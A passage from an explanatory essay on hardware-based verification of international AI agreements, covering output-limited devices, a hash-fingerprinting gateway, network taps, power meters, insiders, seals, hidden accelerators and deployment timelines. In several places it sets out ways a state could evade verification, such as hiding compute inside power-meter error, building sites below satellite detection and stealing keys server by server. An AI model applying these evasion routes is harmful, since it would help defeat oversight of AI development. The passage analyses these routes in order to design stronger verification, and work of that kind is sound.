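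The prover therefore depends more on limiting what the devices can send. The devices would have no internet connection, which also makes it hard for the verifier to send a shutdown command to thousands of them at once. Results would leave through a channel the prover can watch. A pass-or-fail result is one bit, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits. At 1,000 bits a day, stealing that model would take about 22 million years. But 1,000 bits is enough for three 256-bit encryption keys, so the prover should check the content of the messages as well as their length.

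The same idea could protect the computers that analyse the evidence. The verifier would supply and operate a small cluster, while the prover would control the room around it, including its cables and the people leaving. The cluster could take in large amounts of secret data but would be able to send out only a short verdict. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as an open problem.

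### A gateway without a jointly trusted chip

A design published in June 2026 tries to avoid needing any processor that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It works roughly like this:

1. The gateway removes places where someone could hide a message in the traffic, such as small variations in timing.
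2. It calculates hashes of the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to supply the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks it against the rules.

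The prover can see that only hashes are leaving, and the verifier can detect data that doesn't match its hash. If the prover misreported one record in a thousand, the verifier would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record by challenging 3,200 at random.

This approach avoids the supply-chain problem but depends partly on the security of the building, because the gateway is useful only if inspectors can rule out a hidden transmitter or an extra cable. The gateway aims to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving through the monitored cables, but it doesn't prevent the run itself. Repeating AI work exactly is also difficult, because the same job can give slightly different results each time. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

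### In the chip, beside it, or without it

Checks built into an accelerator are the most precise because they can record the code and data directly, but they require trusting a very complicated chip designed mainly for speed. Separate devices can be simpler, come from a supply chain chosen for security, and work with accelerators already in use. They are less precise because they have to infer from outside what the accelerator is doing.

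Network taps, for example, copy data as it moves between chips or servers. Links between accelerators carry terabytes a second over proprietary connections, so tapping them would require redesigning the hardware around the chips. Links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Encryption also makes the copied data unreadable unless the prover shares the keys, which conflicts with confidential computing.

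Power meters are simpler still, but they make cheating easier. If meters can estimate the computing done in a data centre only to within 5%, a prover with 100,000 accelerators might use 5,000 of them for a secret project without being detected. That is enough to count as a major violation under Baker and colleagues' definition.

Baker and colleagues discuss other methods that need no trusted chip, such as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The papers describing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, so a secret project of similar scale could involve many people. If 100 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63%, compared with 18% if 20 people knew. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them, which could make a report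 much less likely, and automating AI research reduces the number of people who need to know.

Insiders can also expose attempts to subvert the hardware. Someone with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's mask. Adding a trojan to thousands of accelerators would therefore create potential witnesses besides the AI researchers.

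Cameras, seals and inspectors make it harder to move equipment or open a server unnoticed, but they can't reveal what an accelerator is calculating. Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seals apparently can be broken, though doing this to much of a data centre without anyone noticing would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. This seems right for counting and guarding chips, but physical access helps less with checking a model's training history.

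Inspectors can also confirm that a machine is off without having to trust its chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require governments to power down AI hardware wherever verification couldn't give enough assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the fallback for known data centres. A shutdown is reliable, but it would also stop legitimate AI services, so governments would be reluctant to use it.

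### Accelerators nobody has declared

Detecting hidden accelerators is probably the weakest part of verification at present. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on controlling known accelerators than on finding hidden ones. Better attestation and timing checks don't help, because a verifier can't run them on a chip it doesn't know about.

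The research group Epoch AI has identified data centres holding only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It linked 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Intelligence agencies can surely do better, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources.

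Small data centres make the problem worse because satellites may miss them. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 5,000 accelerators could therefore be large enough to break an agreement but too small for satellites to find. As developers learn to train powerful models with less computing power, smaller sites will matter more.

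New chips are easier to track than older ones because only a handful of factories make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow each accelerator from the factory to a monitored data centre. Older chips would remain a problem at the start of any agreement because a scheme that relied entirely on licences or flexHEG would miss them, so it would still need informants and intelligence work.

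### How close the technology is

Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but their confidence is mostly about what engineers could eventually build. They say early versions may have to compromise on security and support only simple rules. Petrie and Aarne concede that a nation state can probably defeat today's best enclosures, although nobody outside state programmes knows what this would cost per device.

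Verification may not have to be perfect, though. Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theory model in which an agreement can hold under three conditions:

- Other countries detect cheating quickly enough that the cheat has no more than a 75% chance of winning the race for AI dominance.
- Each side thinks an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- Neither side thinks winning would be much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

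The model shows why speed matters as well as accuracy. But its numbers depend on what governments believe and want, which can't be learned by inspecting hardware.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and concluded that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Counting computations inside the chip, proving how a model was trained, flexHEG and built-in off-switches all still need research. Requiring several governments to sign before a training run can start is even less mature, and Ansari calls it speculative.

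Ansari's conclusion is too broad, because the same study rates physical inspections, power monitoring and chip registries highly for treaties, and those are usable now or nearly so. The ratings are also one researcher's reading of published work, without a formal expert panel. But Ansari is right about the techniques that would let a verifier check the details of a training run without seeing the model. Because a technique can be possible and still be years away, the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

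Ansari also argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals and cameras used by nuclear inspectors. In Ansari's view, editing the circuits of thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for a government. That is reasonable, but stealing keys could be much quicker. One of the 2025 attacks took 15 minutes per server. At that rate, one technician could work through the 1,250 servers that hold 10,000 accelerators in about two months. Ansari considers a backdoor added in the supply chain a more serious threat, because it could affect an entire production run.

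### How long it would take

Devices added to existing accelerators should be ready sooner than new chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG for existing chips in less than two years. This estimate excludes the time needed to manufacture and install the devices. Close monitoring could require one for every accelerator.

Features built into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread use, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. The two ranges are close, but Onni Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they aren't independent.

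Governments could lose their leverage because of the delay. They can most easily insist on new security features while only a few companies make advanced chips, and in Ansari's scenarios that advantage fades between about 2032 and 2036. If serious development began at the end of 2026, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 on Ansari's timetable.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks, so that goal now looks out of reach. Governments that wanted an agreement in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, informants and intelligence agencies, and switch off any accelerators they couldn't check well enough.
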